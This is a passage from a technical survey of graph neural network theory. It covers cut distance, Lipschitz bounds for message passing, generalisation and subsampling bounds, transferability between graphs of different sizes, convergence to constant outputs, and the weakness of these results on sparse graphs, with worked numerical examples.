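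The bound $\|D\|/n$ holds for any two graphs on the same number of nodes and is easy to compute. It also connects cut distance to the absolute perturbations of the previous section, because adding a perturbation $E$ to the adjacency matrix moves the graph by at most $\|E\|/n$ in cut distance.

**Communities.** Graphs can be close in cut distance and still differ greatly in structure. The ten-community random graphs that Gao and colleagues used, with edge probabilities of 0.8 within and 0.2 between communities, have an overall density of 0.26. The graphon of this model is only 0.015 away in cut distance from the constant graphon 0.26, which has no communities. (The maximum is reached when $S = T$ is the union of any five communities, where the density is 0.32 rather than 0.26 on a quarter of the square.) If all nodes have the same features, the outputs of a network with Lipschitz constant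 $L$ on the two models differ by at most $0.015L$. A network therefore needs a large constant to detect communities from the edges alone.

### Adding node features

Levie extends the definition to graph-signals by adding a second term for the features. If $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ are the features at node $x$, with absolute value at most $r$, then

$$\|f-g\|_\square = \sup_{S\subseteq[0,1]}\left|\int_S (f(x)-g(x))\,dx\right|.$$

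For features, $\|f - g\|_\square$ is between half the average absolute difference and the whole of it. The distance between two graph-signals is the smallest value of $\|W - V^\varphi\|_\square + \|f - g^\varphi\|_\square$, with the same matching $\varphi$ in both terms. For example, one copy of a star might have the feature 1 at the hub and 0 elsewhere, while another has the 1 at an outer node. If edges and features could be matched separately, the distance between the two copies would be zero, although any network that uses both edges and features can tell them apart.

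Noise in the features does not average out the way noise in the edges does. If every node has feature 0 and we replace each by +1 or −1 at random, the graph-signal moves by about 0.5 in cut distance, whatever the number of nodes, because $S$ can consist of just the nodes that received +1.

### Every large graph resembles a block model

A block model divides the nodes into groups and fixes a density of edges for each pair of groups. Its graphon is constant on rectangles. The weak regularity lemma of Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan states that, for every accuracy $\varepsilon$, every graph of any size lies within cut distance $\varepsilon$ of a block model with $k$ groups, where $k$ depends only on $\varepsilon$.

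The proof in *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (Rauchwerger and Levie, 2026) starts with all nodes in one group and replaces $W$ by its average. If the cut norm of the error exceeds $\varepsilon$, there are sets $S$ and $T$ for which the average gets the total edge weight between them wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The proof then splits every group by membership in $S$ and $T$, which at most quadruples the number of groups, and averages again within the new groups. Each split raises the mean square of the averaged function by more than $\varepsilon^2$. The mean square cannot exceed 1, so the process stops after at most $\lceil 1/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ splits, with at most $4^{\lceil 1/\varepsilon^2\rceil}$ groups.

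With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lemma allows the block model's edge weight between two sets to be wrong by up to $0.1n^2$. In a graph of 1,000 nodes that is 100,000, so the lemma gives no information about two sets of 300 nodes each, which have only 90,000 pairs between them. The lemma also allows up to $4^{100}$ groups, or about $10^{60}$. Any real graph has fewer nodes than that, so it satisfies the lemma trivially with every node as its own group. Particular graphs may need far fewer groups (the community graphs need ten), but the lemma does not guarantee this.

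The lemma matters mainly because it makes the space of graph-signals compact: every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges in cut distance to some graphon with features. To see why, note that a block model with $k$ groups consists of $k^2$ densities and $k$ feature values. Rounding these numbers to a fine grid leaves a finite list of models, and every graph-signal of any size is within $\varepsilon$ of one on the list. The length of the shortest such list is the covering number $\kappa(\varepsilon)$. Levie proves that, for any $c > 1$ and small enough $\varepsilon$,

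$$\kappa(\varepsilon) \le 2^{k^2},\qquad k = \lceil 2^{2c/\varepsilon^2}\rceil.$$

No finite list of graphs could approximate every graph under a distance that counts differing edges, because large graphs whose edges are chosen by coin toss differ from one another on about half of their node pairs.

### Message passing is Lipschitz in cut distance

On a graphon, a message-passing layer replaces the normalised sum with an integral:

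$$f^{\text{new}}(x) = \mathrm{UPD}\Big(f(x),\ \int_0^1 W(x,y)\sum_{i=1}^m p_i(f(x))\,q_i(f(y))\,dy\Big).$$

The message from $y$ to $x$ is a sum of $m$ products $p_i q_i$, where $p_i$ depends on the receiver and $q_i$ on the sender. Setting $m = 1$, $p_1 = 1$ and $q_1(b) = b$ gives the plain normalised sum. This form also covers the polynomial filters of the previous section if the operator is $A/n$, because each additional power of the operator adds one round of message passing. Sums of this kind can approximate general message functions.

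Levie's theorem requires UPD, $p_i$ and $q_i$ to be Lipschitz and their values at zero to be bounded. Then a network $\Phi$ of this type has a constant $L$ such that, for all graph-signals with features of size at most $r$,

$$\|\Phi(W,f)-\Phi(V,g)\|_\square \le L\,\big(\|W-V\|_\square + \|f-g\|_\square\big).$$

The constant depends on the depth and on the bounds for the layer functions, but not on the number of nodes.

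The proof treats one layer at a time and considers changes to the features and to the graph separately. It assumes that every $p_i$ and $q_i$ has Lipschitz constant at most $\ell$ and absolute value at most $\rho$.

1. *Change the features and keep the graph.* Edge weights are at most 1, and the integral averages over $y$, so aggregation cannot magnify the average change in the messages. Each message is a product of two functions and changes by at most $\ell\rho$ for each of its two factors. Over $m$ products this gives $2m\ell\rho$ times the average feature change, which is at most $4m\ell\rho\,\|f-g\|_\square$.

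2. *Change the graph and keep the features.* The change in output over a node set $S$ is a sum of terms
$$\int_S\int_0^1 (W-V)(x,y)\,p_i(f(x))\,q_i(f(y))\,dy\,dx.$$
If $p_i$ and $q_i$ only took the values 0 and 1, each term would be the difference in edge weight between two node sets, which the cut norm bounds by definition. Values between 0 and 1 cannot do worse, because the integral is linear in each of them and so is largest at the extremes. Functions with both signs split into positive and negative parts, which produces four terms. The total is at most $4m\rho^2\,\|W-V\|_\square$.

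3. *Apply the update.* A Lipschitz function magnifies the differences by at most its own constant.

The second step depends on normalised-sum aggregation, because with plain sums the layer would equal $n$ times the integral and the bound would grow with $n$.

Mean aggregation divides the integral by the degree, which may be close to zero. For example, let half the nodes have feature 1 and half feature 0. One graphon has edges of weight $\eta$ only within each half, and another has them only between the halves. Their cut distance is at most $\eta/4$, yet a node with feature 1 has a neighbourhood mean of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, however small $\eta$ is. The normalised sum at the same node changes only from $\eta/2$ to 0. If every node is joined to at least a fixed share of the others, dividing by the degree amplifies changes by at most a bounded factor, so the mean is Lipschitz too.

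Levie lists GIN and spectral convolutions among the examples, but the theorem applies to them only if normalised sums replace their usual aggregation. The proof also does not extend to all higher-order networks, which compute features for pairs or larger groups of nodes. Some of these networks are discontinuous in cut distance.

The theorem bounds the average change in output over the nodes, not the change at each node. Cutting all 999 links of one node in a complete graph of 1,000 nodes changes the graph by about 0.002 in cut distance. If all features are 1, a normalised-sum layer's output at that node falls from about 1 to 0, but the average change over all nodes is only about 0.002. This has little effect on a prediction about the whole graph, but in a node-level task, the predictions for a small number of nodes can change completely.

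### How the inequality performs on two random graphs

For the two coin-toss graphs with every feature equal to 1, a bound that counts edits allows the output of a normalised-sum layer to change by 0.5 on average, but the outputs at a typical node differ by only about 0.02. With cut distance, step 2 applies with no sign changes and with $m = \rho = 1$, so the cut norm of the output change is at most the distance between the graphs, 0.045. The actual value is about 0.01, so this bound is four or five times too large, but it is small enough to show that the outputs are nearly the same.

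For deeper networks, the bound is informative only on larger graphs. After five such layers, the outputs shrink to about $0.5^5$, or 0.03. The best available constant for this network is 18, so the bound at 1,000 nodes is 0.8, which is too large to rule anything out. The bound falls below the size of the outputs only for graphs of more than about 660,000 nodes.

### Depth

With $T$ layers, the error after each layer becomes an input to the next. Without an update function, the recurrence is

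$$e_{t+1} = 4m\ell\rho\,e_t + 4m\rho^2\,\|W-V\|_\square,\qquad e_0 = \|f-g\|_\square.$$

Even with $m = \ell = \rho = 1$, every layer multiplies the accumulated error by 4, so the constant grows exponentially with depth.

For some networks, the bound grows exponentially with depth only because of how it is proved. Rauchwerger and Levie analyse a simplified network with one feature per node, in which each layer takes the plain normalised sum and may apply an update that maps zero to zero and does not magnify differences. They track the average absolute change through all the layers and convert to the cut norm only at the start and end, so the bound does not gain a factor at each layer. The table applies both arguments to the same network, with features between −1 and 1.

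| Layers | General proof: factor on features | General proof: factor on graph | Simplified proof: factor on features | Simplified proof: factor on graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 84 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,364 | 2 | 20 |

The constant 18 above assumes that features are never negative. Some growth with depth is unavoidable, because a small uniform change in the edge weights, like the 1% growth in the previous section, can change the output roughly in proportion to the number of layers $T$. If each layer also doubles its output, the change is $2^T$ times as large, so the constants for networks with amplifying layers grow exponentially with depth.

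Message functions that multiply features are worse. If each message is the receiver's feature times the sender's, on a large complete graph where every feature starts at 2, the features square at every layer, becoming 4, then 16, then 256. Levie describes the dependence on $T$ as exponential, but his formula for message functions without an upper bound contains the exponent $2^t$ at layer $t$, which is doubly exponential. For three layers with one feature per node and all parameters just above 1, the corresponding formula of Rauchwerger and Levie gives a factor of about 180 million on the features. For trained networks of this kind, the theorem proves that a constant exists but gives no useful value for it. Bounding the message functions, for instance with a sigmoid, removes the double exponential.

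### The extension to realistic inputs and outputs

Levie's original theorem covers undirected graphs with one number per node and compares node outputs under a fixed matching of the nodes. Rauchwerger and Levie extended the results because several researchers, including themselves, had wanted to apply them to cases the original statements didn't cover.

They allow feature vectors of any length, with constants that grow with the length. They add a readout that averages the final node features, so the inequality covers predictions for whole graphs. They state it for cut distance with the best matching. They also include directed graphs and weights between −1 and 1, so a table of share-price correlations with negative entries is a valid input.

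The extension also corrects Levie's explicit constants for networks with an update function, which ignore the direct path from a node's old feature to its new one. If UPD returns the old feature unchanged, the layer passes on every difference in full, but Levie's factor can be smaller than 1 when the message functions are small. The later formula adds a term for this path. This correction does not extend the theorem to sum or mean aggregation.

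### From training graphs to test graphs

Compactness and the Lipschitz inequality bound the gap between a network's average loss on its training graphs and its expected loss on new graphs from the same distribution. Because the space is compact, it can be covered by a finite number $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ of balls of radius $\varepsilon$. Two graphs in the same ball are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so by the Lipschitz inequality the network's outputs on them are close. The rest of the proof shows that the share of training graphs in each ball is close to the ball's probability. This step does not depend on how many parameters the network has.

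Rauchwerger and Levie's version, for $N$ independent training graphs and $C$ classes, states that with probability at least $1-p$

$$|\text{expected loss} - \text{training loss}| \le 2\varepsilon L + B\sqrt{\frac{2\big(2^C\kappa(\varepsilon)\ln 2 + \ln(1/p)\big)}{N}},$$

where $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant of the network and loss combined, and $B$ bounds the size of the loss. The bound holds for all networks in the class at once, so it holds for the trained one. Levie's original bound assumed that the graph determines its label; the new one also allows noisy labels.

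The covering number is so large that the bound is useless as it stands. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $c$ close to 1, the formula gives $k = 2^8 = 256$ and $\kappa = 2^{65{,}536}$, a number with 19,729 digits, and $N$ must be larger still. The original bound requires $N$ to exceed $\kappa^2$. The extension requires only a multiple of $\kappa$, which roughly halves the exponent in the required $N$ but makes no practical difference. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponent of 2 in $\kappa$ itself has 121 digits.

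These figures only illustrate the formula, which Levie proves for sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. At radius 0.5, the formula certainly overestimates the number of balls needed. If we ignore features, one ball is enough, because the constant graphon ½ is within 0.5 of every graphon. But a radius that large makes the first term $L$, which doesn't help either. Levie names the "very slow asymptotics" as the main limitation of the theory and attributes them to a covering number that grows faster than that of any finite-dimensional compact space.

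He suggests looking for smaller subspaces that contain the graphs people actually use. The counting argument works unchanged on a subspace, where it can give reasonable numbers. Suppose that all the graphs in an application lie within 0.01 of one of 20 typical graphs, there are two classes, the loss is between 0 and 1, and $L = 10$. With 10,000 training graphs and $p = 0.05$, the bound is 0.2 + 0.11, or 0.31. This is still loose, but it is below the trivial bound of 1. It is difficult to show that real data are so concentrated.

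Both versions allow any distribution of graphs, but they require the training and test graphs to come from the same one, so neither covers distribution shift. For a test graph from a different distribution, only the Lipschitz inequality still applies, and it is useful if that graph is close to some training graph.

### From a large graph to a sample of its nodes

People who work with very large graphs often train on a random subset of the nodes and the edges among them. Levie's sampling lemma bounds how far such a subgraph is from the original. For a random sample of $k$ nodes (large enough, depending on $r$), the expected cut distance is below $15/\sqrt{\log k}$. Applying the network multiplies this by its Lipschitz constant, so the expected distance between the two outputs is below

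$$\frac{15L}{\sqrt{\log k}}.$$

Here "output" means the graph together with the new node features, since the distance needs a common matching. Levie takes $L$ to be the constant of the network alone. This cannot be right, because a network that always returns zero has constant 0, yet the sampled graph still differs from the original. Rauchwerger and Levie correct this by using the constant of the map that returns both the graph and the features. That constant is never below 1.

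The logarithm has base 2, because the proof sets the number of groups to a power of 2. With $L = 1$, the most favourable case, the bound falls below 1 only when $\log k$ exceeds 225, which requires a sample of more than $2^{225}$ nodes, or about $5\times10^{67}$. For a sample of a million nodes the bound is 3.4, but two graph-signals with features between −1 and 1 can never be more than 3 apart.

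At the end of their proof, Rauchwerger and Levie show that the constant 15 could be any number above $4\sqrt2$, or about 5.7, for large enough $k$. If we ignore the smaller terms, the bound then falls below 1 at about $2^{32}$ nodes, or 4.3 billion. The rate is the greater obstacle, because halving $1/\sqrt{\log k}$ requires raising $k$ to the fourth power. Levie concludes that the theorem justifies subsampling in theory, but the bound is too weak to be informative at any sample size used in practice.

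The slow rate comes from the proof's first step, which approximates the large graph by a block model. This adds an error term in $1/\sqrt{\log k}$, because an arbitrary graph may need an enormous number of groups. The other errors shrink like powers of $k$. Random edges contribute at most $11/\sqrt k$, and the rest comes from groups that are over- or under-represented in the sample.

If the original is exactly a block model with $b$ equal groups, and the features are constant within each group, there is no approximation error. The remaining terms of the same proof are then

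$$(2+r)\sqrt{\frac{b-1}{k}} + \frac{11}{\sqrt k}.$$

For ten groups, $r = 1$ and a sample of 10,000 nodes, this is 0.2, compared with 4.1 from the general bound. For a million nodes it is 0.02.

*Optimal graphon estimation in cut distance* (2017) shows that, for block-structured graphons, the raw sampled graph already achieves the best possible worst-case rate in cut distance. Fitting a block model to the sample and running the network on the fitted densities would remove the noise in individual edges, but it cannot improve that rate. The raw sample does very badly when error is measured by mean squared difference, which counts every random edge in full. For graphs that no small block model describes, better rates require other assumptions, such as a graphon that varies smoothly.

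## Proofs about graphs drawn from the same random model

Levie's bound for sampled subgraphs is weak because it has to hold for every graphon, however irregular. Other proofs reach faster rates by assuming that the training and test graphs both come from one fairly regular random model. As the graphs grow, the network's outputs on both approach the same limit, so they approach each other. A company could then train a recommender on 1,000 of its users and run it on all of them, provided the small graph and the large one follow the same model.

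### The common limit

Suppose every node has a position between 0 and 1, and the weight of the edge between two nodes is the smaller of their positions. The graphon is $W(x,y) = \min(x,y)$. If every feature is 1, a normalised-sum layer on this graphon returns $x - x^2/2$ at position $x$, which is 0.375 at $x = 0.5$. On a graph with four nodes, at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the node at 0.5 gets (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 0.3125. With 1,000 evenly spaced nodes, it gets 0.37475. If we instead treat the weights as probabilities and draw each edge at random, the value at 0.5 typically differs from 0.375 by about 0.014 with 1,000 nodes and 0.005 with 10,000.

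Ruiz, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graphon Neural Networks and the Transferability of Graph Neural Networks*, define the limit for a whole network. Their graphon neural network has the same learned coefficients as the GNN, but an integral against $W$ replaces each multiplication by the graph operator. Nobody needs to run this network. It serves as a fixed point of comparison for two graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ of different sizes:

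$$\|\Phi(G_1) - \Phi(G_2)\| \le \|\Phi(G_1) - \Phi(W)\| + \|\Phi(W) - \Phi(G_2)\|.$$

If the error on a graph with $n$ nodes is $1/\sqrt n$, moving from 1,000 nodes to 10,000 changes the output by at most $0.032 + 0.010 = 0.042$. Moving to an infinitely large graph could still change it by up to 0.032, so the smaller graph limits the accuracy.

### What each proof assumes, and its rate

Ruiz and colleagues cover only graphs with evenly spaced nodes and exact weights, like the first version of the example. They assume that the graphon and the features are Lipschitz functions of position. Their error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, which is looser than necessary for such regular graphs. If the graphon has Lipschitz constant $a$, it differs from its evenly spaced version by at most $2a/n$ at any point. The rest of the proof depends only on that difference, so the error is of order $1/n$, as in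 the example.

Keriven, Bietti and Vaiter (2020), in *Convergence and Stability of Graph Convolutional Networks on Large Random Graphs*, allow random positions and random edges. Each node has a hidden position $x_i$ in a space that may have many dimensions, and an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ with probability $\alpha_n W(x_i, x_j)$. The factor $\alpha_n$ lets the graph become sparser as it grows. The function $W$ may jump between regions, so block models qualify. The error is of order

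$$n^{-1/2} + (n\alpha_n)^{-1/2},$$

provided that $\alpha_n$ is at least of order $\log n/n$. The average number of neighbours then has to grow only like $\log n$, which is about 7 for 1,000 nodes and 14 for a million. Molecules remain outside the theorem because their degrees do not grow at all. Keriven and colleagues use the operator $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, which adjusts to the density automatically. With the plain adjacency matrix, one would have to divide by $n\alpha_n$, and $\alpha_n$ is rarely known.

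Both of these theorems assume that the network is fixed before the graph is drawn. This holds for a test graph but not for the training graphs, because the trained weights depend on them. Maskey, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization Analysis of Message Passing Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs*, therefore bound the error for all networks in a class at once. Their bound covers mean aggregation with general Lipschitz message functions, random positions in a space of dimension $D$, and exact edge weights. The bound on the expected squared error is of order $\log n \cdot n^{-1/(D+1)}$, and the table gives its square root.

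| Result | Setting | Rate | 1,000 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz and colleagues | Even spacing, exact weights | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Keriven and colleagues | Random edges, dense ($\alpha_n = 1$) | $2n^{-1/2}$ | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Keriven and colleagues | Random edges, $\alpha_n = \log n/n$ | $n^{-1/2} + (\log n)^{-1/2}$ | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Maskey and colleagues | All networks at once, $D = 1$ | $\sqrt{\log n}\; n^{-1/4}$ | 0.47 | 0.30 |
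| Maskey and colleagues | All networks at once, $D = 3$ | $\sqrt{\log n}\; n^{-1/8}$ | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Levie | Any graphon | $(\log_2 n)^{-1/2}$ | 0.32 | 0.27 |

These values are calculated with every constant set to one, so they show how fast each bound shrinks, not how large the errors are. In the sparsest case that Keriven and colleagues allow, the rate is as slow as Levie's, so a regular model helps much less when the graphs are nearly sparse.

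The error bounds depend on the dimension of the hidden space in different ways. When Keriven and colleagues compare a single graph with its limit, the dimension affects only the constant. When they match the nodes of two sampled graphs, it appears in the exponent, because the nodes sit at different positions and $n$ random points in $d$ dimensions are typically about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. For $d = 10$, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.50 at 1,000 nodes and 0.40 at 10,000. Ruiz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a one-dimensional hidden space. In Maskey and colleagues' bound, the dimension is always in the exponent, but they report that errors in experiments typically fall faster than the bound.

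The uniform bound also limits the gap between training loss and expected loss. Maskey and colleagues assume that each class has its own random model, and show that the bound on this gap shrinks as either the number of graphs or the number of nodes per graph grows. They tested this on 100,000 synthetic graphs of 50 nodes each. For one-layer networks, the bound was 0.089 on one pair of random models and 0.133 on another. These bounds are useful, unlike those from the covering argument in the previous section, which makes no assumption about how the graphs arise.

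The experiments of Ruiz and colleagues on real graphs are less convincing. They trained networks on random groups of 100 to 900 MovieLens users and moved them to the graph of all 943 users. The difference in error between the two graphs shrank as the groups grew, but a group of 900 already contains 95% of the users. Each user is also connected to only the 40 most similar others, so the graphs are not dense. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subject areas, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 27.9% when they moved a network trained on a 271-paper subgraph to the full graph. With a 1,354-paper subgraph, it rose from 36.6% to 41.8%. The average relative difference in accuracy was 23.1% for the smaller subgraphs and 15.4% for the larger ones, though the second figure comes from only two random subgraphs.

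### Small eigenvalues

The full bound of Ruiz and colleagues contains a condition on the filters. For $T$ layers with $F$ features each, a filter slope of at most $C$ and an input function $X$ with Lipschitz constant $b$, the error on one graph is at most

$$TF^{T-1}\sqrt a\,\Big(C + \frac{\pi n_c}{g_c}\Big)\frac{\|X\|}{\sqrt n} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{3n}}.$$

Here $c$ is a cut-off, and the frequency response $h(\lambda)$ must be constant for $|\lambda| < c$. The number of eigenvalues at or above the cut-off is $n_c$, and $g_c$ is the smallest gap between one of them and the next.

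The cut-off is necessary because the proof compares the eigenvectors of the graph with those of the graphon one at a time. When two eigenvalues are close together, a small change in the graph can thoroughly mix their eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of a graphon can accumulate only at zero, so the gaps there become arbitrarily small. If the filter multiplies all components with eigenvalues near zero by the same number, mixing their eigenvectors doesn't affect the output.

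The graphon $\min(x,y)$ has eigenvalues 0.405, 0.045, 0.016, 0.008 and so on. For a single filter with $C = 1$, constant features and $\|X\| = 1$, lowering the cut-off has the following effect.

| Cut-off $c$ | Eigenvalues above it | Smallest gap | $C + \pi n_c/g_c$ | Nodes needed for a bound below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.36 | 10 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.0079 | 1,190 | 1.4 million |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.00020 | 154,000 | 24 billion |

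A filter with a high cut-off cannot distinguish finer structure from noise. In the random graphs with ten communities from the earlier sections, the constant pattern has eigenvalue 0.26, and every pattern that contrasts one community with another has eigenvalue 0.06. A filter with a cut-off of 0.1 treats these contrasts the same way as noise. Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transferability and discriminability. They suggest that the nonlinearity reduces the trade-off, as was also suggested for the stability theorem on a fixed graph.

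No useful polynomial filter satisfies this condition exactly, because a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. Even the plain normalised sum, $h(\lambda) = \lambda$, fails the condition, although it converges in the example above.

A different argument avoids eigenvectors altogether. If $P$ and $Q$ are two operators with norm at most 1, then

$$P^k - Q^k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} P^i (P - Q) Q^{k-1-i},$$

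so $\|P^k - Q^k\| \le k\|P - Q\|$, and a polynomial filter changes by at most $\sum_k k|h_k|$ times $\|P - Q\|$. This needs no cut-off, no gaps and no smoothness of the graphon.

*Transferability of Graph Neural Networks* (Maskey, Levie and Kutyniok, 2021) proves a bound of this type for a wider class of filters, those with $h(0) = 0$ and a Lipschitz derivative. The graphon may be discontinuous everywhere. The bound is linear in the operator distance between the two graphs, so it gives a rate in $n$ only if we know how that distance depends on $n$.

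Operator distance can be much larger than cut distance. For example, removing all the links of one node in a complete graph of 1,000 nodes changes the graph by 0.002 in cut distance but by 0.032 in operator distance.

Two papers differ on whether anything fails to transfer. *Transferability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) states that some spectral components are not transferable on graphs of finite size. *Graph neural networks and non-commuting operators* (2024) proves that the transfer error of every network that uses several graphs on the same nodes goes to zero as the graphs grow. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns a fixed size and the second the limit.

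The ten-community graphs show that filters can make fine distinctions and still transfer, but only on larger graphs. Random edges alone produce eigenvalues of up to about $0.8/\sqrt n$. At 100 nodes this is 0.08, which is above the 0.06 of the community patterns, so a filter can hardly tell the two apart by eigenvalue. At 1,000 nodes the noise reaches only 0.025, and a filter needs a slope of about 29 to pass the communities and block the noise. Since the distance between the sampled graph and its model is also 0.025, this slope allows an error of up to 0.73 (29 × 0.025). At 10,000 nodes the same calculation gives an error of up to 0.15.

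### When the model itself changes

So far both graphs come from exactly the same model. Ruiz, Wang and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graphon and Graph Neural Network Stability*, let the second graph come from a perturbed graphon $W + E$, where $E$ has size at most $\varepsilon$. For evenly spaced nodes and exact weights, they bound the change in output by

$$TF^{T-1}\Big(C + \frac{\pi n_c}{g_c}\Big)\Big(\varepsilon + \frac{B}{\sqrt n}\Big)\|x\|,$$

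where $B$ depends on how smooth the graphon and the perturbation are. Random edges add a term $4\sqrt{\ln(2n/\xi)/n}$ inside the second bracket, and the bound then holds with probability $1 - \xi$.

With $B = 2$ and $\xi = 0.05$, the sampling terms add 0.47 to the bound at 1,000 nodes and 0.16 at 10,000, and they stay above a perturbation of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ until the graph has about 3.7 million nodes. They are this large partly because the bound is loose. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the two evenly spaced graphs are identical, yet the bound still allows a difference because the proof compares them through the limit instead of directly.

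Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger graphs are more stable. In their experiment, which predicts ratings of the film *Contact* on graphs of 118 to 1,152 films, the relative difference in error between the original and perturbed graphs shrinks with size. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because only the sampling error vanishes as $n$ grows. The term proportional to $\varepsilon$ remains, so a larger sample cannot make up for a wrong model.

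Keriven and colleagues describe the change geometrically, by moving each hidden position $x$ to $x - \tau(x)$. They assume that the chance of an edge depends only on the difference between two positions. The change in the limiting output is then at most a constant times the largest value of $\|\nabla\tau\|$, which measures local stretching. Shifting every point by the same amount, however far, gives $\|\nabla\tau\| = 0$, while stretching the whole shape by 10% gives $\|\nabla\tau\| = 0.1$. Their example is a body scan in which a person raises an arm, so that many points move far but most of the surface hardly stretches. The bound also requires the features to move with the points, at least approximately. In simulations with untrained networks, the output stays the same where the surface only moves and changes where it deforms.

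Another of their theorems covers changes in how often each position occurs, and it doesn't require edges to depend on the differences between positions. If two equally large communities become 60% and 40% of the nodes, their frequencies change by factors of 1.2 and 0.8. The bound is proportional to how far these factors are from 1, which is 0.2 here. This is a mild form of generator shift.

In *Generalization of Graph Neural Networks Is Robust to Model Mismatch*, Wang, Cerviño and Ribeiro (2025) study graphs whose nodes lie on a manifold, a smooth curved space such as the surface of an object. They train on a graph from one manifold and test on graphs from a mismatched one. Their bound on the generalisation gap falls as the training graph grows and rises with the manifold's dimension and the size of the mismatch. They also find that networks that separate rapidly varying patterns more sharply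 are less robust to the mismatch.

### Convergence to a constant

In a graph-level task, the limit is a single vector for the whole random model. Every large graph drawn from that model therefore gets nearly the same output, so the network transfers well between these graphs but cannot distinguish them.

In a coin-toss graph with 1,000 nodes whose features are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each node has about 500 neighbours, so the mean of their features is 0.5 with a typical deviation of 0.013. After one layer of mean aggregation, all nodes of all such graphs therefore have almost the same value. Changing the edge probability from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 leaves the limit at 0.5, although the graphs are then far apart in cut distance. The normalised sum would still depend on the density, because its limit is 0.5 times the edge probability.

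*Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan, 2023) proves that, for some networks of any fixed depth that answer yes or no about a random graph, the probability of a yes tends to 0 or 1 as the graph grows. The result covers graph convolutional and mean networks with average readout, on graphs where every edge has the same probability and node features are independent. The nonlinearity must be Lipschitz, and the limiting vector must not lie exactly on the boundary between the two answers. The result holds whether or not the weights are trained.

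The same law holds for sum aggregation, but for a different reason. The sums grow with $n$ until they push a bounded nonlinearity to one of its limits, and every node ends up with the same extreme values. The proof requires the nonlinearity to be bounded, so it does not cover ordinary ReLU. It also excludes exceptional weights for which the sums cancel on average.

Adam-Day and colleagues tested ten randomly weighted networks for each architecture and depth. The graph convolutional and mean networks had converged to a single answer by about 1,000 nodes. Sum networks needed larger graphs to converge, and they tested these on graphs of up to 100,000 nodes. Single-layer networks also converged, so the effect is not the problem of node features becoming alike when a network has too many layers.

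*Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues, 2024) extends the result from yes-or-no answers to class probabilities. Its theorem covers attention networks and some graph transformers, which also pass information between nodes that share no edge. It holds for block models, several levels of sparsity, and graphs that grow by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. Networks with attention still converge, but later, probably because attention concentrates the average on fewer nodes.

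The consequences for node-level tasks depend on the graph's density. In the denser models, the output at most nodes depends only on the node's own features. In the sparse models, neighbourhoods stay small and differ between nodes, so the network can still use them to label nodes. The graph-level output still becomes constant in the sparse models, because the share of nodes with each type of neighbourhood converges.

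Convergence also requires the random model to stabilise as the graphs grow. If the edge probability alternates between 1/2 for even $n$ and $1/n$ for odd $n$, the share of isolated nodes alternates between almost 0 and about 37%, so the output of a network that computes this share never converges.

Adam-Day and colleagues also ran untrained mean networks on planar graphs from a geographic data set of Alaska, with 1,000 to about 90,000 nodes. The outputs again became more alike as the graphs grew, though more slowly than on the random models. The theorem does not cover these graphs, so the effect is not limited to graphs that meet its assumptions.

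The strongest of those assumptions is that node features are independent of one another and of the edges. In the model of Keriven and colleagues, features depend on hidden position, so nodes at different positions can still have different outputs in the limit. In graph-level tasks, a network can still separate two models if their limits differ, the task Maskey and colleagues analyse. The network cannot learn a label that varies among large graphs from the same model, such as whether the number of nodes is even.

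## Proofs for sparse graphs and distances between neighbourhood trees

The proofs based on cut distance are almost uninformative for sparse graphs, such as molecules and most social and citation networks. Consider a network of 10,000 people with ten friends each. Its adjacency matrix has 100,000 ones among 100 million entries, so its cut distance from a graph with no edges is 0.001. Any two such networks are also within 0.001 of each other, even if friendships form tight circles in one and link people at random in the other. If every node's feature is 1, a normalised-sum layer returns 0.001 at every node, and a second layer returns 0.000001.

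As more people are added but each keeps the same number of friends, all these numbers tend to zero. Le and Jegelka (2023) point out in *Limits, approximation and size transferability for GNNs on sparse graphs via graphops* that even grids and hypercubes converge to the empty graph in cut distance. Levie's Lipschitz inequality still holds for such graphs, but only because a normalised-sum network hardly uses their edges.

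The collapse is gradual, so it affects small graphs less. *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) reports averages of 30 nodes and 32 edges for the chemical compounds in the data set NCI1, and 284 nodes and 716 edges for the proteins in DD. Graphs of those sizes are at distances of about 0.07 and 0.018 from the empty graph, respectively.

*Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie, 2024) suggests rescaling the distance if all graphs in a data set are about equally sparse. For the network of 10,000 people, the factor is 1,000. But rescaling also magnifies the randomness of individual edges. For two random graphs of this size and average degree, it raises the operator-norm bound on cut distance from about 0.0009 to about 0.9. The empty graph is then at distance 1 from either graph, and the rescaled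 bound does not shrink as the graphs grow. The argument that two large random graphs from the same model must be close therefore fails.

### What message passing can see

Another approach starts from the information that a message-passing network uses. The Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm colours the nodes of a graph in rounds. All nodes start with the same colour, or with a colour determined by their feature value. In every round, a node's new colour encodes its old colour and how many of its neighbours had each colour.

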